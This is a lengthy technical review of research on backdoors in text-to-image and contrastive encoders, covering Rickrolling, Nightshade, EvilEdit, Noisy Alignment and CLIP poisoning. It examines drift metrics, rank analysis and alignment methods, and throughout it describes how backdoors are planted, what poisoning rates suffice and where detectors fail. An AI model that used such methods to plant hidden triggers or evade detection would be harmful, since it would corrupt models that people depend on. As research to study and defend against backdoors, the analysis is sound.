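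They also write that the distribution for black-and-white prompts shifts left, "reaching" a change of −0.10, "a 33.4% drop". The −0.10 is a point in the lower tail, not the average loss. The 33.4% matches a fall of 0.10 from a clean similarity of about 0.30.

The test statistic allows a rough estimate of the average effect. With $n$ values in each group, the difference between the means, in units of the groups' pooled standard deviation, is

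$$d = t\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If each of the 120 prompts contributed one value, $d$ is −0.47, a moderate difference. If the standard deviation were 0.03, for example, the mean loss would exceed the controls' by 0.014, which is about a seventh of the figure that Chen and Zhu highlight.

The p-value also needs some caution. Welch's test treats the values as independent, but the 120 prompts and the controls all reuse the same 20 subjects. A test that compared the two groups subject by subject would have only 20 pairs. Chen and Zhu report that the shift is consistent across random seeds, but they don't say whether they varied the seed for generating images or for training the backdoor. Only varying the training seed would show that another run of the attack causes similar damage.

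To show how earlier evaluations missed the problem, Chen and Zhu cite a small fall in CLIP score, from about 0.30 to 0.28, which they attribute to the Rickrolling paper. The clean value of 0.30 in that paper has a different meaning. Struppek and colleagues generated images from the attacker's target prompts with a clean model and measured how well they matched those prompts, as a yardstick for the success of triggered prompts. Their evidence on ordinary prompts consists of other measures:

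| Measure on trigger-free inputs | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the clean embedding | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better) | 17.05 | 17.54 |
| ImageNet accuracy without task-specific training | 69.82% | 69.24% |

All three are averages over general captions or classes, so a severe failure on black-and-white prompts would barely change any of them. The broader criticism therefore still applies.

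The similarity changes of the harmlessly fine-tuned encoder also stay near zero, but Chen and Zhu evaluate it on general prompts. The comparison therefore does not show whether harmless fine-tuning would also impair black-and-white prompts.

It is also puzzling that ordinary requests for black-and-white pictures come out in colour or as cartoons, since the attack trains triggered prompts to produce black-and-white pictures. If the effect of training simply spread from triggered prompts to similar ones, as in the linear-layer calculation, "grayscale photo" should move towards the target and become more reliably grey. Chen and Zhu's Jacobian model allows drift in any direction and does not predict a loss of the style. Measuring whether each drift vector points towards or away from the target's embedding would show what kind of change the theory has to explain.

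For the dog backdoor, Chen and Zhu found no significant difference between target-related and control prompts ($t = 0.21$, $p = 0.83$). With 120 values per group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.23 to +0.28 standard deviations. The result is compatible with a small loss, but an effect as large as the black-and-white one is unlikely. The general pool of subjects includes "a dog", so if Chen and Zhu used that pool as the control, six of its 120 prompts concerned the target, which may have slightly reduced the contrast.

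They argue that the average conceals "severe, targeted failures" among the most vulnerable dog prompts, and support this with the lower quantiles of $\Delta s$:

| Quantile | Dog-related prompts | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0185 | −0.0126 | −0.0059 |
| 5% | −0.0261 | −0.0229 | −0.0032 |
| 1% | −0.0415 | −0.0423 | +0.0008 |

The gap shrinks at lower quantiles, and at the 1% quantile the controls do slightly worse. If each group has 120 values, that quantile depends on only two or three prompts, so the reversal is weak evidence. The gaps at 5% and 10% are also small, and Chen and Zhu give no margin of error. The controls lose up to 0.04 even though they have no connection to dogs, which suggests that changes of this size are normal variation. The table therefore does not establish severe failures specific to the target.

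### Low rank without localisation, and the reverse

The clearest evidence on rank comes from a layer-by-layer analysis in an appendix. For each layer $\ell$ of the text encoder, Chen and Zhu subtract the clean hidden representation of a prompt from the backdoored one:

$$\Delta h_\ell(x) = \tilde{h}_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x).$$

They then apply principal component analysis to these differences over the target-related prompts. Under the black-and-white backdoor, the leading components consistently account for most of the variance across layers. Under the dog backdoor, the variance spreads over more components, and the pattern is less consistent between layers. They describe the dog perturbation in a figure caption as "higher-rank and more diffuse".

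The black-and-white result is more convincing because the prompts cover different subjects. The EVR metric compares near-synonymous prompts about one subject, whereas the layer-wise analysis covers target-related prompts about women, cities and cakes together. Similarity between the prompts is therefore less likely to explain why the drift varies along a few directions. Comparing these prompts with neutral ones in the same encoder would show how unusual the concentration is, but Chen and Zhu describe the analysis only for target-related prompts.

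They propose that an encoder represents a style as a direction shared by many prompts, so a change along that direction would affect every prompt about the style. They suggest that objects occupy more compact regions, so damage to one stays contained. The layer-wise evidence for this contrast comes from one style (black and white) and one object (dogs), so it may not generalize to others.

Chen and Zhu call the dog backdoor "more localized" than the style backdoors, meaning that it affects a smaller neighbourhood, but its drift has a higher rank. By their account, then, low rank and localisation do not occur together, which makes it harder to claim that backdoors leave a single signature.

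"Localized" can mean that drift is greater near the target than elsewhere, or that it reaches only a small region around the target. By the ratio of drift scores, the black-and-white backdoor is the most localized of the three and the dog backdoor the least. The dog backdoor could count as more localized only by the size of the affected region, which Chen and Zhu do not measure. A narrow effect and a weak one both produce a low average over 120 prompts, but separate scores for prompts such as "a dog", "a husky" and "a wolf" would distinguish them. In either sense, the dog backdoor does not combine strong localization with low rank, so the two properties cannot jointly define a signature of all encoder backdoors.

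*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) provides broader evidence that styles are more fragile. It attacked 91 objects and 30 art styles by adding mislabelled images to training data, and found that the styles were easier to corrupt. The paper suggests this is because a style fills the whole image, while an object occupies part of it. This explanation does not require any difference in rank, so the fragility of styles does not confirm the geometric account.

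### A backdoor that leaves ordinary prompts alone

Textual Inversion adds a new concept to a text-to-image model by learning the embedding of a placeholder token. An attacker can use that token as a trigger. Chen and Zhu test such a backdoor with a black-and-white target, training only the token's embedding. The similarity changes for target-related and control prompts largely overlap and centre on zero, with a few negative outliers.

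The structure of the attack explains most of this result. A prompt without the placeholder never uses the altered embedding, so the encoder computes exactly what it did before and the drift is zero. The linear-layer calculation also gives zero drift, because looking up a token's embedding is a matrix multiplication in which every token has its own input direction. These directions do not overlap, so training one token's embedding does not change another's.

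Because the denoiser is unchanged and the seed is the same, the images should be identical too. The outliers therefore need another explanation, such as small differences between runs of the software or a placeholder that also occurs in some of the test prompts. If the software is responsible, the outliers show how much $\Delta s$ can vary when the attack has not affected a prompt. Researchers could use that variation as a noise level for judging the small gaps in the dog table.

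Chen and Zhu conclude that damage depends on how the attacker injects the backdoor, which qualifies their abstract's statement that poisoning the encoder causes persistent corruption without a trigger. An attack can displace ordinary prompts only if it changes weights that those prompts also use. Chen and Zhu class both Rickrolling and Textual Inversion as encoder-side attacks, but only Rickrolling changes such weights.

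### Nightshade and the spread of damage

Nightshade is meant to deter people from training models on artists' work without permission. The attack makes a model generate the wrong image for an ordinary word, with no hidden trigger, so that a request for a dog, for instance, produces a cat. In Chen and Zhu's terms, "dog" is the trigger and "cat" the target.

Chen and Zhu reproduce the Nightshade attack with 100 mislabelled images from a dataset of cats and dogs. Prompts with "dog" drift most, cat prompts less, and controls least. The CLIP similarity of cat prompts also falls relative to controls. They report no significance test, sensitivity or rank for this attack, so the result concerns only localisation and loss of image quality.

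They do not list the parameters they trained. The reported drift means that the text encoder changed, and in their limitations section they describe the backdoors they study as the result of tuning its weights. They don't say whether the denoiser changed too. If it did, the fall in CLIP similarity could come from either component. The Rickrolling experiments don't have this ambiguity because the denoiser was frozen.

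Their reproduction also differs from Shan and colleagues' optimised attack. In that attack, each poisoned image still looks like a dog to a person and has a correct caption, but a small perturbation makes the model's image features resemble those of a cat. About 100 such images were enough for the attack to succeed. With plain mislabelling, the effect on Stable Diffusion XL was weak at 500 images and obvious at 1,000. Chen and Zhu combine plain mislabelling with the smaller number of images and report no success rate.

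Shan and colleagues studied a different neighbourhood, that of the poisoned word. They grouped 2,000 concepts by their distance from it in the text encoder's embedding space and counted how often the images failed to show the requested concept. For Stable Diffusion XL, the failure rates were:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
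| 0 | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models fail on fewer than 8% of images, so the vast majority of concepts show no measurable damage. These results are stronger evidence of localisation than a comparison between two groups of prompts, because they show how the damage declines with distance. They also show that the affected region grows with the number of poisoned images. However, Shan and colleagues measured failures in images, not drift or rank, and they do not state which components of the models they trained, so the damage could come from the denoiser.

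The spread around the poisoned word suggests another explanation for Chen and Zhu's result. "Cat" is the attack's target, but it is also close in meaning to "dog", the poisoned word. Cat prompts may have drifted because of that similarity, in which case they would have drifted whatever the target was. A pair of words further apart in meaning would distinguish the two explanations. Shan and colleagues used several such pairs, including one with "hat" as the poisoned word and "banana" as the target. If fruit prompts drifted more than other prompts unrelated to hats, the target would be the likely cause.

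Poisoning one concept can also damage related concepts that lie far from it in embedding space. Shan and colleagues found that poisoning "fantasy art" also impaired the model's output for prompts about dragons and paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, although "dragon" lies far from "fantasy art" in the text embeddings. They then poisoned 28 art styles and tested 195 artists associated with them, using prompts that named only the artist. With 200 poisoned images, the failure rate was between 91% and 96% across four models. An audit restricted to near-synonyms such as "grayscale" and "monochrome" would miss these effects.

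Many local attacks can also add up to global damage. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 separate concepts with 100 images each, the average match between images and prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, and FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. Prompts that no attack had targeted also produced noticeably worse images. By contrast, when Struppek and colleagues used Rickrolling to put 32 backdoors in one encoder, ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, perhaps because the attack explicitly preserves how the encoder handles ordinary captions.

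### Backdoors in the denoiser

Chen and Zhu leave attacks on the denoiser to future work. These attacks cause no drift in the text embeddings, so a comparable test would have to measure displacement inside the denoiser. Researchers studying these attacks have mostly asked how to recognise a triggered input or which weights an attacker needs to change.

EvilEdit shows what a geometric test could examine. According to Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, this attack edits the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers, for example to make "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. These weights are matrices that act on the text embeddings. Let $W$ be one of them, $a$ the embedding of the trigger phrase and $b$ that of the target. The smallest change to $W$ that sends $a$ to the place where $b$ used to go is

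$$\Delta W = \frac{W(b-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

It moves the output for any other embedding $h$ by

$$\Delta W\,h = \frac{a\cdot h}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,W(b-a).$$

All these shifts lie along one line, and their size depends on how much $h$ overlaps with the trigger phrase. For $a = (1, 0)$, an embedding at (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the full shift and one at (0, 1) receives none. Such an edit would therefore cause rank-one drift, concentrated around the trigger rather than the target. "Cute dog" would move towards the zebra, while "zebra" would move only as far as it overlaps with "beautiful dog". EvilEdit's actual procedure may include further terms, and later layers can spread the change over more directions, but researchers could test this prediction by comparing the keys and values of the clean and edited models.

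Wang and colleagues measure something else, the change in the denoiser's noise prediction from one step to the next:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c) = \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\, \hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $\hat\epsilon_t$ the predicted noise at step $t$, and MSE the mean squared error. For ordinary prompts the predictions change steadily. For triggered prompts they jump at certain steps, which vary by attack. The repair method that Wang and colleagues built on this finding retrains the first 20% of the denoising process for BadT2I, which poisons image-caption data, and the first 60% for EvilEdit and for an attack based on DreamBooth, a method for personalising models.

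These jumps over time are much clearer for some attacks than for others. A detector based on them was 96% accurate for VillanDiffusion and 91% to 94% for two versions of BadT2I, but only about 75% for EvilEdit and the DreamBooth attack. The jumps are also a property of triggered prompts. Wang and colleagues calibrate the detector on 500 clean samples but do not separately examine trigger-free prompts near the target, so the stability they report for ordinary prompts could hide the kind of local failure that Chen and Zhu describe.

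In studies of the weights, "local" can also mean that a backdoor occupies a small part of the network. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.5 by training about 18 million of its 1,066 million parameters. The trained parameters were all in the upsampling part of the U-Net. The attack success rate was 99.95%, and training more blocks did not necessarily strengthen the backdoor. Although the attack changes a small part of the network, it may still affect a wide range of concepts.

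Wu and colleagues also measured the average absolute difference between clean and backdoored weights. In infected U-Nets, the normalisation layers changed most, followed by the ResNet layers and the transformer blocks. The average difference measures the size of a change but not its rank, and the change in the normalisation layers may not be low-rank. These layers typically multiply each channel by its own number, so if many of these numbers change independently, the outputs can shift in as many directions as there are channels.

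Some evidence suggests that backdoors damage ordinary images. Wu and colleagues report that in Stable Diffusion v1.5, BadBlocks worsened FID by 4.3%, compared with 73.4% for an attack on the U-Net at the same poisoning rate. FID is an average over many kinds of image, so these figures do not show which kinds were damaged.

BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion would require different tests. BadDiffusion attacks models that generate images without a text prompt, and the attacker adds a visual pattern to the starting noise. These models have no neighbourhood like that of "grayscale photo", so researchers would first have to define one among noise inputs or images. VillanDiffusion also covers text-to-image models. Chen and Zhu class it as a denoiser-side attack, but Wu and colleagues list both the U-Net and the text encoder among the components it alters. The drift metrics would therefore apply unchanged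 to its text encoder.

### How general the signature is among diffusion backdoors

The experiments support different parts of the signature for different attacks:

| Attack | Drift of target-related prompts | Rank of the change | Effect on their images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, black and white | 9.43 times control | low across layers | worse than controls |
| Rickrolling, blur | 3.17 times control | no layer-wise result | no test reported |
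| Rickrolling, dog | 1.50 times control | higher and more diffuse | no significant difference |
| Nightshade reproduction | greater than control | not measured | worse than controls, no test reported |
| Textual Inversion | zero for prompts without the placeholder | no drift to analyse | almost none |
| Attacks on the denoiser alone | zero in the text encoder | not measured in the denoiser | not measured near the target |

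Only the black-and-white version of Rickrolling has support in every column. Drift near the target seems more general than low rank, since it also appears with the blurry target and with Nightshade, though "cat" may have drifted because it is close to "dog". The evidence fits a narrower claim than Chen and Zhu's: fine-tuning a text encoder to plant a style backdoor can displace related prompts along a few shared directions. It does not establish a signature of diffusion backdoors in general, because the dog backdoor does not fit the pattern and attacks on the denoiser remain untested.

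## The experiment that extends the claim to contrastive learning

Chen and Zhu extend their claim beyond diffusion models with one experiment on Noisy Alignment, a data-poisoning attack that a different group, Chen and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025.

### How Noisy Alignment works

MoCo v2 trains its encoder to match two random, slightly altered crops of the same picture. In Noisy Alignment, each poisoned picture combines a trigger-carrying image of something unrelated, such as a panda, with an ordinary image of the target class, such as a lorikeet. If one crop lands on the panda and the other on the lorikeet, the loss counts them as a matching pair. The encoder can lower that loss by ignoring the panda's features and treating the trigger as a sign of a lorikeet.

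A defence test supports this account. When Chen and colleagues trained an encoder without random cropping, the attack success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell too, from 66.1% to 36.1%, because contrastive learning also depends heavily on cropping.

To measure success, they freeze the trained encoder and fit a linear classifier to its embeddings. Their main tests use ImageNet-100, a set of 100 image classes, with about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training data. With MoCo v2 and a ResNet-18 network, the classifier assigned 84.8% of triggered images to the target class and labelled 68.3% of clean images correctly. The strongest earlier poisoning attack in the comparison reached 55.1%. Results for other contrastive methods varied widely:

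| Contrastive method | Success rate of Noisy Alignment | Clean accuracy | Success rate of BadEncoder, whose attacker controls training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 84.8% | 68.3% | 97.1% |
| BYOL | 71.4% | 79.2% | 98.4% |
| SimSiam | 97.1% | 66.5% | 94.2% |
| SimCLR | 64.8% | 70.1% | 95.1% |

Chen and Zhu test only MoCo v2. They do not report the success rate of their own poisoned encoder, so readers can't tell whether the measured drift came with a backdoor as strong as the published one.

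Clean accuracy is a poor measure of damage near the target. It ranged from 67.6% to 68.4% across the five poisoning attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on MoCo v2. If ten of the 100 classes were birds and accuracy on each fell by five points, overall accuracy would fall by only half a point, less than the 0.8-point spread between attacks.

Methods for detecting backdoors lost most of their power on ImageNet-100. DECREE scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, but only 0.31 on ImageNet-100, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SCAn, which uses statistics to pick out the poisoned class, always found it on CIFAR-10 but never on ImageNet-100. These failures do not contradict Chen and Zhu, because neither method measures how far trigger-free images have moved. They show that the attack leaves no obvious trace on the dataset used for the geometric test.

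### The collapse of triggered embeddings

Chen and colleagues support their decomposition into alignment and compression by measuring the embeddings. They plot the singular values of an embedding matrix, where smaller values mean less spread. They also track how much the embeddings of triggered images vary perpendicular to the target direction during training. They report that this variation collapses, as the calculation predicts.

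This evidence comes from the part of their work where the attacker can pair triggered and target images during training, so the collapse is best established for a more powerful attacker than Noisy Alignment assumes. The collapse also concerns images with the trigger, whereas the geometric signature concerns images without it.

### The lorikeet test

Chen and Zhu use the default configuration of Noisy Alignment, with MoCo v2, ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100. Their target is the lorikeet, a small parrot. They compare the Semantic Drift Scores of three trigger-free groups: lorikeets, birds as semantic neighbours, and unrelated controls. They call the groups "prompts", although MoCo v2 takes only images.

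The birds drifted more than the controls and slightly more than the lorikeets. Chen and Zhu call the second finding "an apparent puzzle". They argue that the attack pulls triggered images towards a fixed target direction, so the deformation occurs in the neighbourhood around the target.

No other experiment in their paper separates a target from its neighbours in this way. In the diffusion tests, the black-and-white prompts included both the target phrase and its near-synonyms. Only the lorikeet result therefore supports the prediction that neighbours move more than the target, and the difference there is small.

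The extra lorikeet images in the poisoned data could also produce that difference. If 650 images make up 0.5% of the training set, the set has about 130,000 images, or 1,300 per class. Each poisoned picture also contains a target image, so the poisoned encoder is trained on about 50% more pictures of lorikeets than a clean one. This might steady or shift the lorikeet embeddings whether or not a trigger is present. Researchers could check by training another encoder on the same combined pictures without the trigger.

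Chen and Zhu report none of their other metrics for this case, including the local sensitivity $g$ and EVR@k, and they give no significance test or number of images. They also test only one target and one contrastive attack. They could have tested more targets, because Chen and colleagues published their code and had already planted backdoors for more than a dozen other classes, including another bird, the little blue heron. With two to four targets in one SimSiam encoder, the success rate stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%.

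The test also does not show whether the drift does any harm. The harm could be measured as the share of ordinary birds that a linear classifier on the frozen encoder mislabels as lorikeets. If the attack pulls neighbours towards the target, this share should rise. The diffusion experiments showed the opposite failure, where ordinary requests for black-and-white pictures produced colour ones. Two attacks can therefore have similar drift scores even when one pulls neighbours towards the target and the other pushes them away.

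### What the PCA plot can show about rank

The evidence for low rank is a pair of plots made with principal component analysis. Under the clean encoder, the embeddings are spread out. Chen and Zhu report that under the poisoned encoder, the bird embeddings are "compressed into a narrow, linear manifold aligned with the target direction", while the controls remain stable. They conclude that the backdoor causes a low-rank deformation and that this "mirrors" what they found in diffusion models.

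However, the plots show embeddings, while the diffusion analysis applied the same method to drifts. Collapsed embeddings do not imply low-rank drift, because the drift has to contain whatever spread the attack removes. Suppose the bird embeddings spread in fifty directions perpendicular to the target direction before the attack. If the attack compresses them fully onto the target direction, their drifts spread in the same fifty directions. A diffuse cloud that collapses to a line is therefore a sign of high-rank drift, the opposite of what Chen and Zhu define as low-rank. Partial compression gives the same result with smaller drifts. The collapse would be a low-rank change only if the bird embeddings already varied along a few directions.

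The low-rank claim could still hold in a weaker sense, since the poisoned embeddings themselves would have low rank, but a two-dimensional plot cannot confirm this. It shows only two of several hundred directions, and Chen and Zhu do not report how much of the variance those two capture under each encoder. The singular values they computed for text prompts, if also computed for the embeddings and for the drifts, would settle whether each has low rank.

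### Aligning two encoders with a rotation

Before computing drift, Chen and Zhu had to put the two encoders into a common set of coordinates. They used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings one set of points closest to another. Let the columns of $A$ be the poisoned encoder's embeddings of certain images and those of $B$ the clean encoder's embeddings of the same images. In the notation of Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, the problem is

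$$\min_R \lVert B - RA \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\top}R = I.$$

The rotation $R$ minimises the sum of squared distances between each rotated embedding and its counterpart. The condition on $R$ prevents stretching, so the rotation preserves all distances and angles within an encoder.

Suppose a clean encoder places two images at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another encoder places them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both images then have a drift score of 1, although the distance and angle between them are the same in both encoders. Rotating the second pair of embeddings by a quarter turn maps it onto the first, and both scores fall to 0.

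Some alignment of this kind is unavoidable, because a contrastive loss does not fix the orientation of the embedding space. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found that a single rotation plus a shift of the mean came close to mapping embeddings between independently trained image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP. The match was approximate, so even models that nobody had attacked still differed somewhat after alignment. They add that the shift mainly improves the cosine similarity between individual embeddings, which the Semantic Drift Score is based on. Chen and Zhu do not say whether their alignment included such a shift.

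They fitted the rotation on unrelated controls, and this choice favours the result they report. The fitted rotation minimises drift for the controls, but not for lorikeets and birds. For instance, a rotation can carry any two perpendicular unit vectors exactly onto any other two, so two controls with perpendicular embeddings in both encoders would show no drift, however different the encoders were. The controls therefore "remain stable" in the plots partly because the rotation was fitted to them.

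The rotation may also be wrong in directions that the controls do not constrain. If the controls are vehicles and furniture, they provide little information about the directions that distinguish one bird from another. A 30-degree error in those directions would give embeddings in the affected plane a drift score of $1-\cos 30^\circ$, or about 0.13, without changing the controls' scores. Lorikeets and other birds would both drift more than the controls, and by similar amounts, which is the pattern Chen and Zhu found. A large and varied set of controls would reduce this error, but Chen and Zhu do not report how many control images or classes they used.

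Two checks would need no further training. One is to fit the rotation on half of the control images and measure drift on the other half. The other is to exclude from the fit a family of similar classes that the attack did not target, such as dogs. If the dogs then drift as much as the birds do, the attack on lorikeets does not explain the birds' drift.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, offers a third. It shows how the Procrustes distance varies with the number of dimensions and compares it with a baseline computed after shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that each embedding is paired with the wrong one. The same baseline here would show how closely a rotation can match controls that do not correspond.

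### The missing comparison between clean encoders

A better alignment would not close the largest gap in the experiment. The argument below is an analysis of the design, not a published result.

In Rickrolling, the backdoored encoder starts as a copy of the clean one, so every difference between them comes from the attacker's fine-tuning. For the lorikeet test, Chen and Zhu almost certainly trained the clean and poisoned encoders separately. They do not describe how they trained the clean encoder, but in the default configuration they adopt, the victim pre-trains on the poisoned data for 300 epochs (passes through the data). If the poisoned encoder had started from the clean one, the two would have shared most of their coordinates and needed little rotation.

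Separate training runs differ even without poison, because the starting weights, the order of the images and the random crops all affect where the encoder places an image. Using the same random seed would not remove this variation, because the poisoned images change the batches and the two runs soon diverge. Drift between a clean and a poisoned encoder therefore combines the effect of the poison with ordinary variation between runs.

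Ding and colleagues show how large that variation can be. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They had to delete about 85% of the components before the Procrustes distance exceeded the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random seed. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 70%. They therefore call a change detectable only when it exceeds the difference between seeds. The same rule applies to MoCo v2, though the figures may not carry over because BERT is not a contrastive encoder.

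Applying it requires a second clean encoder. Suppose the mean drift scores came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Encoders compared | Birds | Controls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean and poisoned | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| clean and second clean | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

In the first comparison, birds drift twice as much as controls, but the poison would account for only 0.02 of the 0.10 gap. With several runs of each kind, researchers could also judge whether that 0.02 is larger than chance variation would produce.

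Birds may well vary more between clean runs than controls do. Training has to settle fine distinctions between similar classes, and different runs may settle them differently. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, provide a hint of this. They poisoned models that sort unlabelled images into groups, and measured how accurately the models grouped trigger-free images:

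| Share of poisoned images | ImageNet-10 (ten distinct classes) | ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 88.9% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 88.4% | 25.1% |
| 15% | 88.8% | 37.2% |
| 20% | 90.2% | 35.1% |

Clustering accuracy barely changed on the distinct classes. On the dog breeds it varied by 15 points, with no relation to the amount of poison, which looks more like variation between runs than damage from the attack. Zhou and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of telling breeds apart. Their second measure of clustering quality, normalised mutual information, stayed between 40.6 and 42.3 on the same breeds, so the variation in accuracy may come more from how the model assigned images to groups than from the embeddings.

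Their study also comes closest to a second test of damage to trigger-free images under a contrastive attack. In one variant they poisoned a single class of ImageNet-10, and accuracy on trigger-free images was 89.3%, compared with 89.5% for the clean model. They did not report accuracy by class, so we can't tell whether classes close to the poisoned one lost more accuracy. The earlier study by Li, Pang and colleagues looked at the neighbours of clean target images, but only inside the backdoored encoder. As of October 2026, Noisy Alignment appears to be the only contrastive attack for which anyone has published the drift of trigger-free neighbours.

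### An object target where the theory favours styles

The choice of target creates a conflict with the diffusion results. The lorikeet backdoor shows a low-rank collapse, but in the Rickrolling experiments the drift for the dog, which is also an object, spread over more directions than the drift for the black-and-white style. Chen and Zhu conclude from the dog that strong low-rank dominance "is characteristic of style-based encoder backdoors". Yet they present the lorikeet result as a match for the diffusion findings, when it matches only the black-and-white case.

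The difference between the attacks might explain this. Noisy Alignment compresses triggered images, while Rickrolling moves triggered prompts to the target and keeps other prompts in place. An image encoder may also represent a lorikeet differently from how a text encoder represents the word "dog". Either explanation would mean that the geometry depends on the attack or the encoder, which would weaken the claim of a common signature.

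Measuring the drifts may also resolve the conflict. If the birds did collapse from a diffuse cloud, their drift has high rank, like that of the dog prompts. Both object targets would then differ from the black-and-white style.

Repeating the lorikeet test with a style as the target would be hard because MoCo v2 trains its encoder to ignore both styles used in the diffusion experiments, black-and-white and blurry. During training, it randomly turns 20% of the crops grey and blurs half of them, and rewards the encoder for disregarding the change. It is easier to give both experiments the same target by using Rickrolling to plant a lorikeet backdoor in the text encoder and measuring prompts about other birds.

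### Noisy Alignment on CLIP

Chen and colleagues also adapted their attack to CLIP. Instead of a target image, they used a caption describing the target class and paired it with unrelated images carrying the trigger. They trained CLIP from scratch on 50,000 image-caption pairs, 250 of them poisoned, and the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images. When the poisoned pairs used images of the target class instead, the rate was 87.1%. This fits their view that an attack works better when it also teaches the encoder to ignore an image's original content.

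They say that 0.05% of the pairs are poisoned, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%, the same rate as in their MoCo v2 experiments. Huang and colleagues report that other attacks on CLIP have succeeded at 0.01%, which is one-fiftieth of that rate.

In a further comparison they fine-tuned two pre-trained models, CLIP and SigLIP, which is a relative of CLIP with a different contrastive loss, and trained another CLIP model from scratch:

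| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 60.2% | 100.0% |
| SigLIP, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 99.0% |
| CLIP, trained from scratch for 50 epochs | 16.2% | 93.1% |

The attack therefore works on CLIP, but nobody has measured the signature there. Its success does not imply the same geometry, because the poisoned pairs act through captions rather than through two crops of one picture. When Chen and colleagues fed the image-only version of their poison directly to CLIP, it succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for an older method that puts the trigger on target images. The layout that gives Noisy Alignment its advantage on MoCo v2 gave it no advantage on CLIP.

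The fine-tuned models would make a better test than MoCo v2 because they start from an existing checkpoint. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of that checkpoint on the poisoned pairs and another on the same data without the poison, then compare both with the original. The clean copy would provide the missing baseline. With CLIP's text encoder, they could also measure bird captions alongside bird photographs.

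Comparing CLIP models trained separately from scratch would again require a rotation, but the text encoder offers a way to check it. Gupta and colleagues found that a rotation fitted only on images also aligned the two models' text embeddings. Researchers could therefore fit the rotation on photographs alone and measure drift on captions. If captions about birds drifted more than captions about furniture, by a wider margin than between two clean models, fitting the rotation to the controls could not explain the excess.

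## Attack and defence experiments on CLIP

Researchers have attacked CLIP itself since 2021. They usually report how often the trigger works and how accurate the model remains on ordinary images, neither of which measures drift. But some experiments measured distances between embeddings, swapped a poisoned encoder for a clean one, or pushed an encoder away from its poisoned state. Those results help locate the backdoor within CLIP.

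### Poisoning during pre-training

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. To plant a backdoor, they put a small checkerboard patch on unrelated images and paired them with captions that mention the target. They tested the models by zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares an image with one caption for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and picks the closest. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time.

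An attacker who only wants the model to misclassify one chosen image needs far fewer pairs. The attack requires no trigger, because the attacker adds that image to the data several times with captions that name the wrong class. With three pairs in 3 million (0.0001%), the attack succeeded 40% of the time. In a second dataset of 15 million images, it succeeded 20% of the time with 15 pairs.

For comparison, Carlini and Terzis cite an average poisoning rate of 1% for earlier backdoors in supervised classifiers and 0.1% for poisoning semi-supervised ones. One reason for the gap is that the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs. Carlini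 and Terzis also note that contrastive models fit their training data more closely, relative to test data, than supervised classifiers do, so a few examples can have a large effect.

The comparison also favours CLIP attacks because Carlini and Terzis could replace the captions, whereas the 1% figure comes from "clean-label" attacks, which must leave every label correct.

The required number also depends on the training set-up. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, poisoned the same dataset and reached much higher success rates:

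| Poisoned pairs in 3 million | Carlini and Terzis | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | not reported as a success rate | 95.26% |
| 300 | about 50% | 98.1% |
| 1,500 | not compared here | 99.94% |

Bansal and colleagues used captions such as "a photo of a banana", which closely match those in the zero-shot test. Carlini and Terzis used existing captions from the dataset in which the target word appeared. The two groups also trained for different numbers of epochs and with different batch sizes, so the captions may not explain the whole difference in their results.

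Training on a poisoned pair can change either encoder, since it can lower the loss by moving the patched image's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the image's. Carlini and Terzis wanted to poison the image encoder, so they used many different captions. They reasoned that training would more easily change how the model embeds the trigger than how it embeds every caption.

They also measured how tightly triggered images cluster. Two ordinary images typically had a cosine similarity of 0.1, while two images with the trigger had a similarity of 0.78. For a large set of unit vectors $v_i$ with average $\bar v$, these figures determine the spread around the centre:

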